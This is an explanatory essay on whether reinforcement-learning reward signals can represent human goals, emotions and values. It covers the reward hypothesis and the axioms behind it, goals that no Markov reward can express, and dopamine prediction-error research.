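# Whether reward signals can represent human emotion, motivation and values

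## What a reward signal is, and three ways it could represent a mind

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how a decision-maker can learn from the consequences of its actions. The learner tries actions without being shown the correct one, and at each step it receives a single number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. A chess program may receive +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A robot in a maze may receive −1 for every step inside, so the sooner it leaves, the higher its total reward. Over many attempts, the learner comes to choose the actions that have brought more reward more often.

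Neuroscientists and psychologists use the same mathematics to describe how animals learn, and some computer scientists believe it describes goals in general, including human ones. This raises the question of how much of a mind one number can represent. A reward can only be higher or lower, but people's fears, cravings, loyalties and principles are each about something in particular.

### The agent and its numbers

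The theory divides the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) places even the agent's own body in the environment. At each time step the agent observes something, acts, and then receives a new observation and a reward. For a hungry animal, the reward is a signal that arises inside the animal when the food arrives, not the food itself.

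The reward signal is the stream of these numbers, R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on. A reward function is the rule behind them: so much for a won game, so much for a step in the maze. The agent's aim is the total over time, and in a common version of the theory later rewards count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts as 1, the same reward one step later counts as 0.9, and ten steps later it counts as about 0.35. Discounting also keeps the total finite. At this rate, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

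No agent can observe G in advance, so many agents estimate it. The value function V(s) is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward to expect from situation s onwards, given how it behaves. Unlike rewards, which come from the environment, values are the agent's forecasts and may be wrong. An empty corridor yields no reward, but it can have a high value because it leads to the kitchen. An agent that estimates values chooses actions by them, because the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to little reward later.

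The forecasts improve through their errors. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′ and receives the reward R, the reward prediction error is

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error δ is the reward the agent has just received, plus the discounted reward it now expects from here on, minus what it expected a moment ago. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new information, V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where the step size α sets how far.

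Suppose a tone sounds in a rat's cage at unpredictable moments. Food with a reward of 1 arrives one step later, and the trial ends. The rat starts with no expectations, so V(tone) = 0, and its step size is 0.5. Because nothing follows the food, the middle term is zero when it arrives, so the error is 1 − V(tone).

| Trial | V(tone) before the food | Error at the food | V(tone) after the food |
|---|---|---|---|
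| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 |

The reward for the food was 1 on every trial, while the value of the tone climbed towards 1 and the error at the food shrank towards 0. Meanwhile, an error grew at the tone. Silence predicts little, so its value stays near 0, and when the tone sounds on the fourth trial the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.875 − 0, or about 0.79. The surprise has moved from the food to the tone. If the experimenter now withholds the food, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875. This error, which drives the rat's learning, is strongly negative even though the reward is zero and nothing painful has happened to the rat.

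### Reward and its neighbours

Several everyday words are close in meaning to "reward", and one example shows how they differ. A woman training for a marathon gets up at six on a wet morning to run. If her brain learns as the rat does in the example, her reward is the number that her learning machinery receives at each moment of the run, which neither she nor anyone else can read directly. Her preference is a ranking, in which running comes above staying in bed. Utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes, such as finishing the race in April, so that the prospects she prefers have higher expected utility. If her choices were consistent enough, an observer could work out her utilities from them without assuming that her brain receives any signal.

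Her pleasure is how good the run feels, and the first two kilometres do not feel good. Her motivation is the pull that got her out of the door, and it can be strong even on a morning when she expects no pleasure. Her fear when her knee twinges is an emotion. It is about the knee, and it makes her ready to stop. Her values, in the ordinary sense, are what she holds to be worth caring about. For example, she thinks her promise to run with her brother is worth keeping even on days when the run does not attract her. In the term "value function", "value" has a narrower meaning, a forecast of reward.

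Introductions to reinforcement learning often compare reward to pleasure and pain. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* reports that Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, and Julia Haas, a philosopher of mind at DeepMind, discussed this comparison in 2023 and did not agree on how reward and pleasure relate. The argument for keeping them apart used the example of an athlete who, much like the runner, endures pain in training for the sake of later success. This example is not enough to separate reward from pleasure, because an agent whose reward was its momentary pleasure would also train through the pain if it forecast enough pleasure later. A value function makes it possible to accept low reward now for more later. Separating the two would require a case in which forecasts of pleasure cannot explain the behaviour.

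Their remark about motivation is better supported. Someone who likes pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it. Similarly, the standard reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions but not its reward function.

### Two claims about reward

Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) holds that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it among three assumptions that have shaped the field.

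The hypothesis as stated is too loose to prove or refute, because "goals" and "well thought of" could mean many things. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes it exact. The paper defines a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observes and does. A goal fits the hypothesis if some reward function, with some rule for discounting, ranks all the agent's possible ways of behaving in the same order as the preferences do. Under these definitions, such a reward function and discounting rule exist exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms.

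They also distinguish cases by whose goal it is. If a runner's reward depends only on what she experiences, the goal is subjective. If a coach awards her points based on what the coach sees and wants, the goal is objective, and the points reflect the coach's preferences. Much of artificial intelligence resembles the coached case, because the system receives rewards based on its designer's goal.

The hypothesis matters so much to its supporters because they also take intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals. In an interview on AIhub, Sutton described intelligence as "just the computational part of the ability to achieve goals", a definition that comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. Bowling and colleagues explain that if this premise is right and every goal comes down to reward, then solving the problem of maximising reward is enough to build artificial intelligence.

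Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, later proposed the stronger "reward-is-enough" hypothesis, that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the places and mislead rivals who are watching. Even an arbitrary reward, such as +1 for every round pebble collected, might require an agent to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent quarrying tools or found a company. They also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich enough environment would in practice become generally intelligent.

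Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote that these are separate hypotheses. Sutton's is about whether rewards can express every goal, while Silver and colleagues' is about what abilities an agent would develop by pursuing any one of them. Some human goals might be impossible to express as rewards even if the pebble collector became highly intelligent. Equally, rewards could express every goal and the pebble collector might still never learn to do more than sort pebbles.

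Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that received no reward until the end of a game of Go, then +1 for winning or −1 for losing, and from that alone discovered new openings and learned to balance attack and defence. But Go is a small, closed world. Applying the result to language or social life is an extrapolation, and the paper offers no theoretical guarantee of how fast such learning would be. In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the hypothesis for most of the abilities it is meant to cover, from perception and language to social intelligence, and calls the approach a "reductio ad lucrum", a reduction to gain. Silver and colleagues acknowledge a debt, at least on language, to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by reinforcement. They see their approach as different because a reinforcement learning agent can build up and use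 an internal state.

### Choices, mechanism and content

Even if both hypotheses were true, it would remain unclear whether a reward signal can represent the runner's mind, because "represent" has at least three meanings here. A signal could represent her choices, if an agent maximising it would do what she does, running on wet mornings and stopping when the knee hurts. It could represent how her brain works, if her brain contains such a signal and learns from it. Neuroscientists look for this signal mainly in the firing of neurons that release dopamine. Finally, it could represent what her fear or her promise is about, if it carries the information that her knee frightens her and that she gave her word to her brother.

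It is easy to find a reward that represents someone's choices because, as Silver and colleagues note, any behaviour maximises some reward if one picks the reward to fit. If the runner gets 1 for whatever she does next and 0 for anything else, she is a perfect maximiser. A falling stone is one too, given a suitable reward for falling. We learn something about the runner only if the reward is fixed in advance and attached to results rather than to the acts themselves, so that it predicts what she will do on a morning that no one has yet observed.

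Even if a reward function passed this test, the mechanism behind the choices would remain unknown. A rulebook that paired each situation with an action could produce the same choices without using a reward. Silver and colleagues call their main hypothesis "agnostic" about the nature of the agent. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that a human brain may develop by learning to maximise an intrinsic reward signal. This is an additional claim that needs evidence from brains.

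An animal can also learn from a reward signal exactly as the theory describes and still make choices that fail to maximise that signal. After one trial, the rat estimates the tone's value at 0.5. It is then offered a choice between the tone, which always brings food worth 1, and a morsel it already knows is worth 0.6. If it always goes by its estimates, it takes the morsel, never hears the tone again, and so never corrects its mistake. An observer who tried to infer the rat's rewards from its choices would wrongly conclude that the food after the tone is worth less than 0.6 to it.

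People fall short of their goals too, as the runner does when she sets the alarm and then sleeps through it. To the objection that experiments have shown human choices to be irrational, Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. This defends the reward hypothesis, which is about goals, but it also makes people's choices weaker evidence about what their rewards are.

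A prediction error also doesn't specify content, that is, what the error is about. On its second trial the rat expected 0.5 and got 1, so its error was 0.5. An unexpected half-sized portion would have produced the same error, and nothing in the number distinguishes the two events, or food from water. Similarly, a stab of pain in the knee and a message that her brother has dropped out might lower the runner's reward by equal amounts, though she fears for her knee and is disappointed in her brother.

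A defender of reward can reply that the signal does not need to carry all this, because the rest of the agent does. The runner sees the message, feels where the pain is and remembers the promise. Silver and colleagues respond similarly to the worry that reward is too impoverished to learn from, saying that an effective agent links reward to features of what it observes and also uses other signals. This is a fair account of the agent, but it means that perception and memory, rather than the signal, distinguish the fear from the disappointment. Silver and colleagues mention emotions only once, in a list of further abilities that readers might consider as serving reward. Fear may well serve reward by sparing the runner an injury. Reward would then help explain why she is capable of fear, but we would still have to look elsewhere to learn what she is afraid of.

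A signal could also have content without settling anything else. Suppose a nerve carries pain only from her left knee, so her brain can locate the trouble from the nerve's firing. We would still have to look at her choices to find out whether she weighs that pain against her promise consistently enough for one reward function to reproduce her decisions.

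## Which goals can be written as a single reward number

People rarely attach numbers to their goals. A runner may know that she would rather finish the race than win a bet, but not by how many points. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues starts from preferences instead, so we can use it to test particular human goals. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on the history before it. If a goal breaks any of the theorem's five axioms, no Markov reward can express it.

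### Five conditions on preferences

The preferences cover lotteries over histories as well as single histories, because an agent can rarely be sure how things will turn out. Entering a race, for example, might be a lottery with a 70% chance of finishing and a 30% chance of an injury. An agent prefers one way of behaving to another if, at every length of history beyond some point, it prefers the lottery that the first leads to. This definition allows for goals with no fixed end, such as staying healthy.

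Four of the axioms come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. One of them, completeness, requires that, given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A person can be indifferent between an apple and a banana, but having no view on how they compare would violate the axiom. Philosophers dispute whether people's deepest values satisfy it.

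Transitivity means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. If she prefers juice to tea instead, her preferences run in a circle, and no reward function can represent them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that the differences in reward around a circle of three options always add up to zero, but each of her preferences requires a positive difference. Groups can have circular preferences even when none of their members do. Suppose three friends are planning a holiday. One ranks mountains over sea over city, another ranks sea over city over mountains, and the third ranks city over mountains over sea. Majorities of two to one then prefer mountains to sea, sea to city, and city to mountains.

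Independence means that mixing each of two options with the same third option does not change which is better. If someone prefers tea to coffee, they also prefer a coin toss between tea and juice to one between coffee and juice.

Continuity requires that if someone prefers a holiday abroad to one at home, and either to a broken leg, then at some probability of breaking a leg abroad they are indifferent between going and staying. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study a preference that violates this condition, which they call "Safety First". Under it, any chance of a catastrophe, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. They prove that such a goal needs a list of rewards in order of priority rather than one number. Few people act on this preference consistently. For example, a parent who drives a child to the beach accepts a tiny risk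 of a fatal crash for a day out.

Bowling and colleagues added the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires each step t to have a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that going through t first multiplies the difference in appeal between any two possible sequels by γ(t). Suppose a traveller values a week in Venice at 10 and a week at home at 4. If a dull train journey has γ = 0.5, putting the journey first shrinks the gap from 6 to 3.

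Preferences contain no numbers, so the axiom expresses this through lotteries. The traveller must be indifferent between these two:

- a 2/3 chance of the journey followed by Venice, and a 1/3 chance of home without the journey
- a 2/3 chance of the journey followed by home, and a 1/3 chance of Venice without the journey

If the journey itself has a reward of −1, the journey and Venice together are worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the journey and home together are worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Both lotteries have an expected value of 4.

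Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a reward function r and a discount function γ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u, where

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the step t followed by the history h, and u is 0 for the empty history. For a history of three steps, the rule gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same at every step, this is the discounted total G that a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises.

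Preferences determine the relative sizes of rewards but not their scale, so doubling every reward doesn't change the goal. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has no meaning on its own. They compare rewards to a sentence's form and preferences to its meaning, since two sentences can differ in form and mean the same thing.

However, changing the rewards carelessly can change the goal. In one of their examples, a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. She could then collect the most reward by running slowly every other day. To keep her original goal, she must lose as much reward for getting slower as she gains for getting faster, so that slowing down and then returning to her earlier time gives her no net reward.

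### A taste for variety

A woman eats out on two evenings and likes variety. She prefers French then Greek food to French twice, and Greek then French to Greek twice. Writing F and G for the meals, the formula above gives the four possible histories these values:

u(F·F) = r(F) + γ(F)r(F)

u(F·G) = r(F) + γ(F)r(G)

u(G·F) = r(G) + γ(G)r(F)

u(G·G) = r(G) + γ(G)r(G)

French then Greek ranks above French twice only if γ(F)r(G) > γ(F)r(F), because the reward for the first meal cancels out. Likewise, Greek then French ranks above Greek twice only if γ(G)r(F) > γ(G)r(G). If both discounts are positive, the first condition requires r(G) > r(F) and the second requires r(F) > r(G), which is impossible. Setting a discount to zero does not help, because the second meal would then count for nothing and she would not care whether it was a repeat.

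Her preferences are coherent. If we assign 1 to each mixed pair of meals and 0 to each repeated pair, the expected value ranks every lottery over the four histories as she does, so her preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But they violate temporal γ-indifference. A discount can only shrink the difference in value between Greek and French food on the second evening, whereas her preference between them reverses depending on what she ate on the first.

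Letting the reward depend on the date would not help either. Greek food could then earn different rewards on Monday and Tuesday, but the same comparisons would still require Tuesday's Greek meal to earn both more and less than Tuesday's French meal.

The dinner example has the same structure as a counterexample in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), published two years before the theorem. In the paper, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and tries to convey it to a learner, Bob, through rewards alone. Alice may describe the task as a set of acceptable policies (rules for what to do in each situation), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob might take. The paper proves that, for each kind of description, there are tasks no Markov reward can convey. The counterexample has two situations and two actions, and Bob must take a different action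 in each situation, so two policies are acceptable. Any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both situations.

Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. The human equivalent might be a teacher who will mark strictly or leniently but wants to treat all her pupils alike. Whether strict marking of one essay is good or bad depends on how she marked the others, so no reward for marking a single essay can capture what she wants.

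They also describe a task that depends on what the agent would do in a situation it never reaches. Someone may want to be a person who would refuse a bribe, even if nobody ever offers her one. No reward can distinguish her from a corruptible person who is never offered a bribe either, because both live through the same events. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that two ways of behaving are equally good if they lead to the same histories. This assumption is convenient for engineering but leaves out much of what people mean by good character.

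To see how common such failures are, Abel, Dabney and colleagues generated small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. Nearly every setting included some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The failures are therefore not confined to a few contrived cases, though the experiment doesn't measure how many human goals fail, because it used random sets of policies. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward for a given task and environment or report that none exists.

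### Adding memory

A reward can exactly express the preference of the woman who likes variety if her situation includes what she ate last. The reward is 1 for a meal that differs from the last one and 0 for a repeat. It is still Markov because the memory of her last meal is now part of the latest step.

The remedy works very generally. Bowling and colleagues point out that anyone who satisfies the first four axioms has a utility u for every history, so we can define the reward for a step t after a history h as the amount it adds:

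r(t;h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards always sum to the right total. But in general the agent has to remember everything that has happened to compute them, which may be more than any real agent or observer can manage. After thirty evenings of choosing between two cuisines, there are more than a billion possible histories. An agent that treats each history as a separate situation never meets the same situation twice, so it cannot learn from having been there before.

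*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) examines how much memory a goal needs. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical situation, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and both conditions still hold after every possible next step. He proves that the merged histories are the smallest memory sufficient for a broad class of ways to evaluate a plan step by step. If the diner cares only about the dinners still to come, the billion histories reduce to two, one for each possible last meal. Someone who wants to avoid every cuisine she has eaten in the past week needs to remember seven evenings.

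Emotional life may need much more memory. Haskell's framework can compare the same plan after a traumatic history and after an elating one. If a person's response depends on the details of every past hurt, few histories might be treated as equivalent. His result also assumes complete, transitive and continuous preferences over a limited number of steps, and it combines present and future in more general ways than adding up rewards. The result therefore measures how much memory a preference needs, but needing little memory does not guarantee that a Markov reward can express the preference.

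### Caution, and the freedom to leave

Memory also matters for attitudes to risk. Most people would rather have $900,000 for certain than an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $1,000,000 on average. A reward function can express this for a single prize by giving $2,000,000 less than twice the reward of $900,000. Caution about a total that builds up over time is harder to express, because the reward for each gain then depends on the earlier gains.

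Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no Markov reward can express this second kind of caution. If two reward functions rank every possible path through life in the same order, with a constant discount of at least 0.5, their totals can differ only in scale and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Economists model caution by transforming the total, for example by taking its logarithm, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. This keeps the paths in the same order but changes more than the scale and zero point, so no second reward function can produce the transformed totals.

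An example from Bowling and colleagues shows why. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then picks 0 or 1. If it dislikes uncertainty in the total enough, it will pick the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. Like the diner, the agent must remember what happened before.

Skalse and Abate's proof covers all conceivable paths. They acknowledge that the bent scale is possible in some environments, for instance when each position can be reached by only one route, because the agent's position then shows how it got there. When the position does not show this, an agent can keep a running total of its past rewards. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this total a "stock" and show that an agent that tracks it can optimise a broader class of goals than one that does not.

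Memory helps less with what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". People have many such goals. Suppose two women spend their whole lives in the same village, and one is free to leave while the other would be stopped at the border if she tried. If neither ever tries to leave or learns whether she could, their histories are identical, but many people would much rather be the woman who is free to leave.

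An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one known environment, because someone can work out which places have no way back and penalize entering them. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single ordinary reward works in every environment, except when the modal element makes no real difference. They consider a separate reward for each environment a poor substitute, because reinforcement learning is meant for agents that do not know their environment in advance. One could reply that a person also has to find out where such places are, and could update her penalties as she learns. Her reward would then depend on her beliefs about what is possible as well as on what has happened to her, which is more than a Markov reward usually includes.

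### The parent who tosses a coin

The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between giving it to her daughter and giving it to her son, but she would rather toss a coin than choose either child outright. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that a coin toss between two equally good options is exactly as good as either. The expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the rewards for the two gifts, which can't be greater than both, so an agent that maximises expected reward never needs to toss a coin.

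Defenders of expected utility reply that the outcomes are wrongly described. Losing a fair toss is different from being passed over, because only being passed over would give the son reason to complain. If the fair procedure is part of the outcome, "the daughter wins the treat in a fair toss" can be worth 1 and "the mother picks the daughter" 0. The toss is then worth 1 whichever way the coin falls, and the mother's preference for it satisfies independence.

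This is a reasonable description of what she cares about, but the outcome has to record that the toss was fair. If it recorded only that a coin came down heads, a coin rigged in the daughter's favour would earn the same reward of 1. Completeness then requires the mother to rank an impossible lottery, in which her daughter is certain to win a fair toss. She could reasonably have no opinion about it. A reward function gives it a value anyway, although this will never affect what she does.

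After losing the toss in Machina's story, the son points out that his mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister, and asks her to toss again. She refuses because he has had his chance. An agent with a reward of 1 for every fair toss would keep tossing for as long as it could. To match the mother's goal, the reward must count only the first toss, so she must also remember whether she has already tossed the coin.

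Some other goals are best met by choosing randomly between actions. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things treat the limits of survival as constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal gains 1 unit of food and loses 1 unit of safety by going into an open field, and gains 1 unit of safety but no food by staying in its den. It wants as much food as possible, provided that its expected safety does not fall below zero. Going to the field for certain would break this limit, so the animal prefers an even chance of field or den, which gives an expected 0.5 units of food and 0 units of safety.

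If each option is mixed equally with staying in the den, the certain trip becomes an even chance of field or den, with 0.5 food and 0 safety. The original even chance becomes a one-in-four chance of the field, with 0.25 food and 0.5 safety. Both options are now within the limit, so the animal prefers the one that began as the certain trip because it provides more food. Independence forbids this reversal of preference. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same arithmetic.

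Recording more of the history does not solve this problem, because the limit applies to an average over possible histories, and no single history contains that average. It is less clear whether animals have goals of this form. Hamidi and Deacon infer that they do because bodily variables have lethal limits. But an animal that gave death a very low value would also avoid danger, and it would satisfy independence. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to see whether the animal's choices reverse as the example predicts.

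### Whether redescription makes the hypothesis empty

The diner and the mother both fit the reward hypothesis once we describe their situations in more detail. But if we can always add detail, no preference could count against the hypothesis. Even circular preferences would fit, such as those of someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. These preferences are no longer circular if we treat tea chosen over coffee and tea turned down for juice as different outcomes.

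A similar problem arises if a task is defined as one fixed way of behaving, because we can then pick a reward to fit it, as with the falling stone. Skalse and Abate therefore require a reward to rank all policies correctly, including those that are not optimal. This matters because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so how the reward ranks the rest affects what they do.

Redescription also makes testable predictions if we limit it in advance. Suppose the diner remembers only her last meal, and a Thai restaurant opens. If she eats French on Monday and Greek on Tuesday, a reward for not repeating the last meal gives French and Thai the same value on Wednesday. If she reliably chooses Thai, this description of her goal is wrong. We could then give her a longer memory, but that would be a new hypothesis with its own predictions. Redescription becomes untestable only if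 we extend her memory after every surprise and never predict what she will do next.

It also matters whether the added detail is something the person cares about. The mother can explain why a fair toss differs from favouritism, and she would give the same explanation for other treats and children. The tea drinker may have no such explanation, in which case the extra detail only relabels her choices.

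These distinctions help explain why researchers who agree about the mathematics draw different conclusions from it. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, an earlier workshop version of Skalse and Abate's work, claims in its abstract to disprove the hypothesis with tasks that no Markov reward can express. But Sutton's wording does not mention Markov rewards, and some of these tasks do have a reward given enough memory.

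In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that writing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, so anyone who does this should ask whether the axioms suit that goal. They say this excludes risk-sensitive goals, among others, because of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate independence. This is true of people who place a special value on certainty. But someone who is merely cautious about her total can satisfy independence, and representing her goal needs only a running total.

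Abel and colleagues recommend being open to other ways of describing goals, and they note that preferences are only one of these. Abel and Ho have since listed several more, including constraints, logical formulas that refer to time, and short programs that produce rewards, and they class all of these as able to express more than Markov reward. They explain that Markov reward has lasted because it lets an agent efficiently build up the value of a long plan from the values of its parts, which many planning and learning algorithms depend on.

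## Whether the brain computes a single reward number

In the example of the rat and the tone, the prediction error first appears when the food arrives, moves to the tone as the rat learns, and turns negative if the food doesn't come. Starting in the 1980s, the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded the same pattern in monkeys' neurons. More recent recordings suggest that the brain computes many such errors at once, and that some of them don't involve reward.

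### Juice, light and dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons release to influence other neurons. The dopamine neurons relevant to reward lie in the midbrain, and their fibres reach into the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. Before 1997, researchers had linked dopamine to reward because cocaine prolongs its effects and rats press a bar to stimulate its pathways electrically, often in preference to food. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) explained what individual dopamine neurons were doing.

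When a drop of juice reached an untrained monkey without warning, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst. The monkey then learned to touch a lever for juice when a light came on. After several days of training, the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice should have come. That moment was more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time.

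A prediction error disappears once the juice is expected and turns negative when expected juice doesn't come, whereas neurons that only responded to juice would have kept firing at the predicted drops. In a further experiment, the burst returned when the juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, so the neurons' firing depended on both whether and when the monkey expected juice.

The finding that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors has held up well. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites more than twenty reports of these signals in monkeys. But individual neurons show the pattern less consistently than the average does. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, a study of rats, only 13 of 44 neurons changed their firing significantly for positive errors and 7 for negative ones.

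To compute a reward prediction error, the brain needs a measure of the reward itself, and Schultz and colleagues assumed that dopamine neurons receive this measure from elsewhere in the brain. These neurons fired the same kind of burst for a morsel of apple as for a drop of juice, which suggests that the brain has put both rewards on one scale by the time the signal reaches them. But puffs of air to the hand and drops of salt water produced no such bursts, so the scale may cover good things better than bad ones.

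According to the paper, an animal with only this signal could also learn the wrong lesson, such as approaching food when it is thirsty. One number may be enough to learn from when there are few choices. In more realistic settings, the animal also needs to know what kind of reward it got and which cue predicted it.

### Many expectations of the same reward

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron compares a reward with the same expectation, the average reward. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) tested an idea from machine learning in which different neurons learn different expectations. This happens automatically if some neurons give more weight to rewards that are better than expected and others to rewards that are worse than expected.

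Suppose food worth 1 unit of reward arrives on half of all trials, and two channels each learn to predict the reward. The first channel's estimate moves three times as far after a positive error as after a negative error of the same size, so it settles at 0.75. The second channel has the opposite weighting, so its estimate settles at 0.25. A portion worth 0.5 then produces an error of −0.25 in the first channel and +0.25 in the second, even though the average of their estimates, 0.5, equals the average reward.

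Dabney and colleagues looked for this in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. The amount of water at which firing switched from below the resting rate to above it varied between neurons. A neuron's switching point in half of its trials predicted its switching point in the other half, which would not happen if the variation were random noise. As the theory requires, neurons with higher switching points also responded more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones.

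In a second task, other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Ten of 31 neurons responded to the 50% odour as if it were significantly better than the midpoint, and nine as if it were significantly worse. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total. The researchers could also reconstruct the range of possible rewards from the neurons' combined responses. The samples are small, but in the mouse with the most recorded neurons, activity rose in 6 of 16 neurons and fell in 5 after the same 5-microlitre reward. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports similar diversity in primates' anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the frontal cortex.

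Neurons also differ in how steeply they discount the future. A single discounted value does not separate a reward's size from its delay. If one channel halves the value for each second of waiting, a reward of 1 in one second and a reward of 4 in three seconds are both worth 0.5. A second channel that keeps 90% of the value per second gives them values of 0.9 and about 2.9, so comparing the two channels shows which reward is coming.

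Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, taught mice that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Some of the 50 neurons they analysed responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others faded gradually as the delay grew. On average, each second of waiting reduced the reward's value to 56% of what it had been, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across neurons. A reward 3.75 seconds away therefore keeps about 38% of its value for a neuron one standard deviation above the average, but about 2% for a neuron one standard deviation below.

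The mice also travelled along a virtual track towards water. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount rates in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, so the rate seems to depend partly on the neuron and not only on the task. Location may matter too. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum reflected different time horizons.

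Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. They used odours that predicted water of different sizes or after different delays. According to *Many Possible Futures* (2025), an account by their own institute, the Champalimaud Foundation, neurons varied separately in how they responded to delay and to size. Together, their responses to an odour mapped how much water might come and when. When rewards usually came late, the neurons became more sensitive to distant rewards, but their order of sensitivity stayed the same. The paper's supplement lists only 43 identified neurons from six mice, so the map is reconstructed from a small sample.

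Sousa (2024), in her doctoral thesis, points out that Dabney and colleagues had reconstructed the range of reward sizes only from responses to the water, when it was too late for the mouse to act on the information. The new map is available at the odour, early enough that it could guide a choice. Both studies still use a single reward number, however. The neurons differ in the rewards they predict and how far ahead they predict them, but in the models each learns from the same amount of water.

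### Errors about features, flavours and actions

Some dopamine neurons differ in which parts of a situation they respond to. In recordings from mice in a virtual-reality maze, dopamine neurons varied in how they responded to the animal's position, its speed and what it saw, but responded much more uniformly to the reward at the end. To explain this, Lee, Sagiv and colleagues (2024) propose in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* that each neuron computes the error for the part of the reward forecast based on certain features of the situation.

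Suppose a rat expects a reward of 0.6 because of a light and another 0.3 because of a smell. When food with a reward of 1 arrives, two neurons each receive half of the reward. One subtracts the light's forecast, giving an error of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the other subtracts the smell's, giving 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. These errors add up to 0.1, the same as the ordinary error of 1 − 0.9. On this model, the brain spreads one number over many neurons, and each neuron's error carries some information about the cue it came from.

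*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* provides some support for the model. Dopamine neurons that project to a part of the striatum with visual inputs also responded to visual features, as the model predicts. But according to the study, these responses could come from another visual area, in which case they would not be evidence for the proposed loop.

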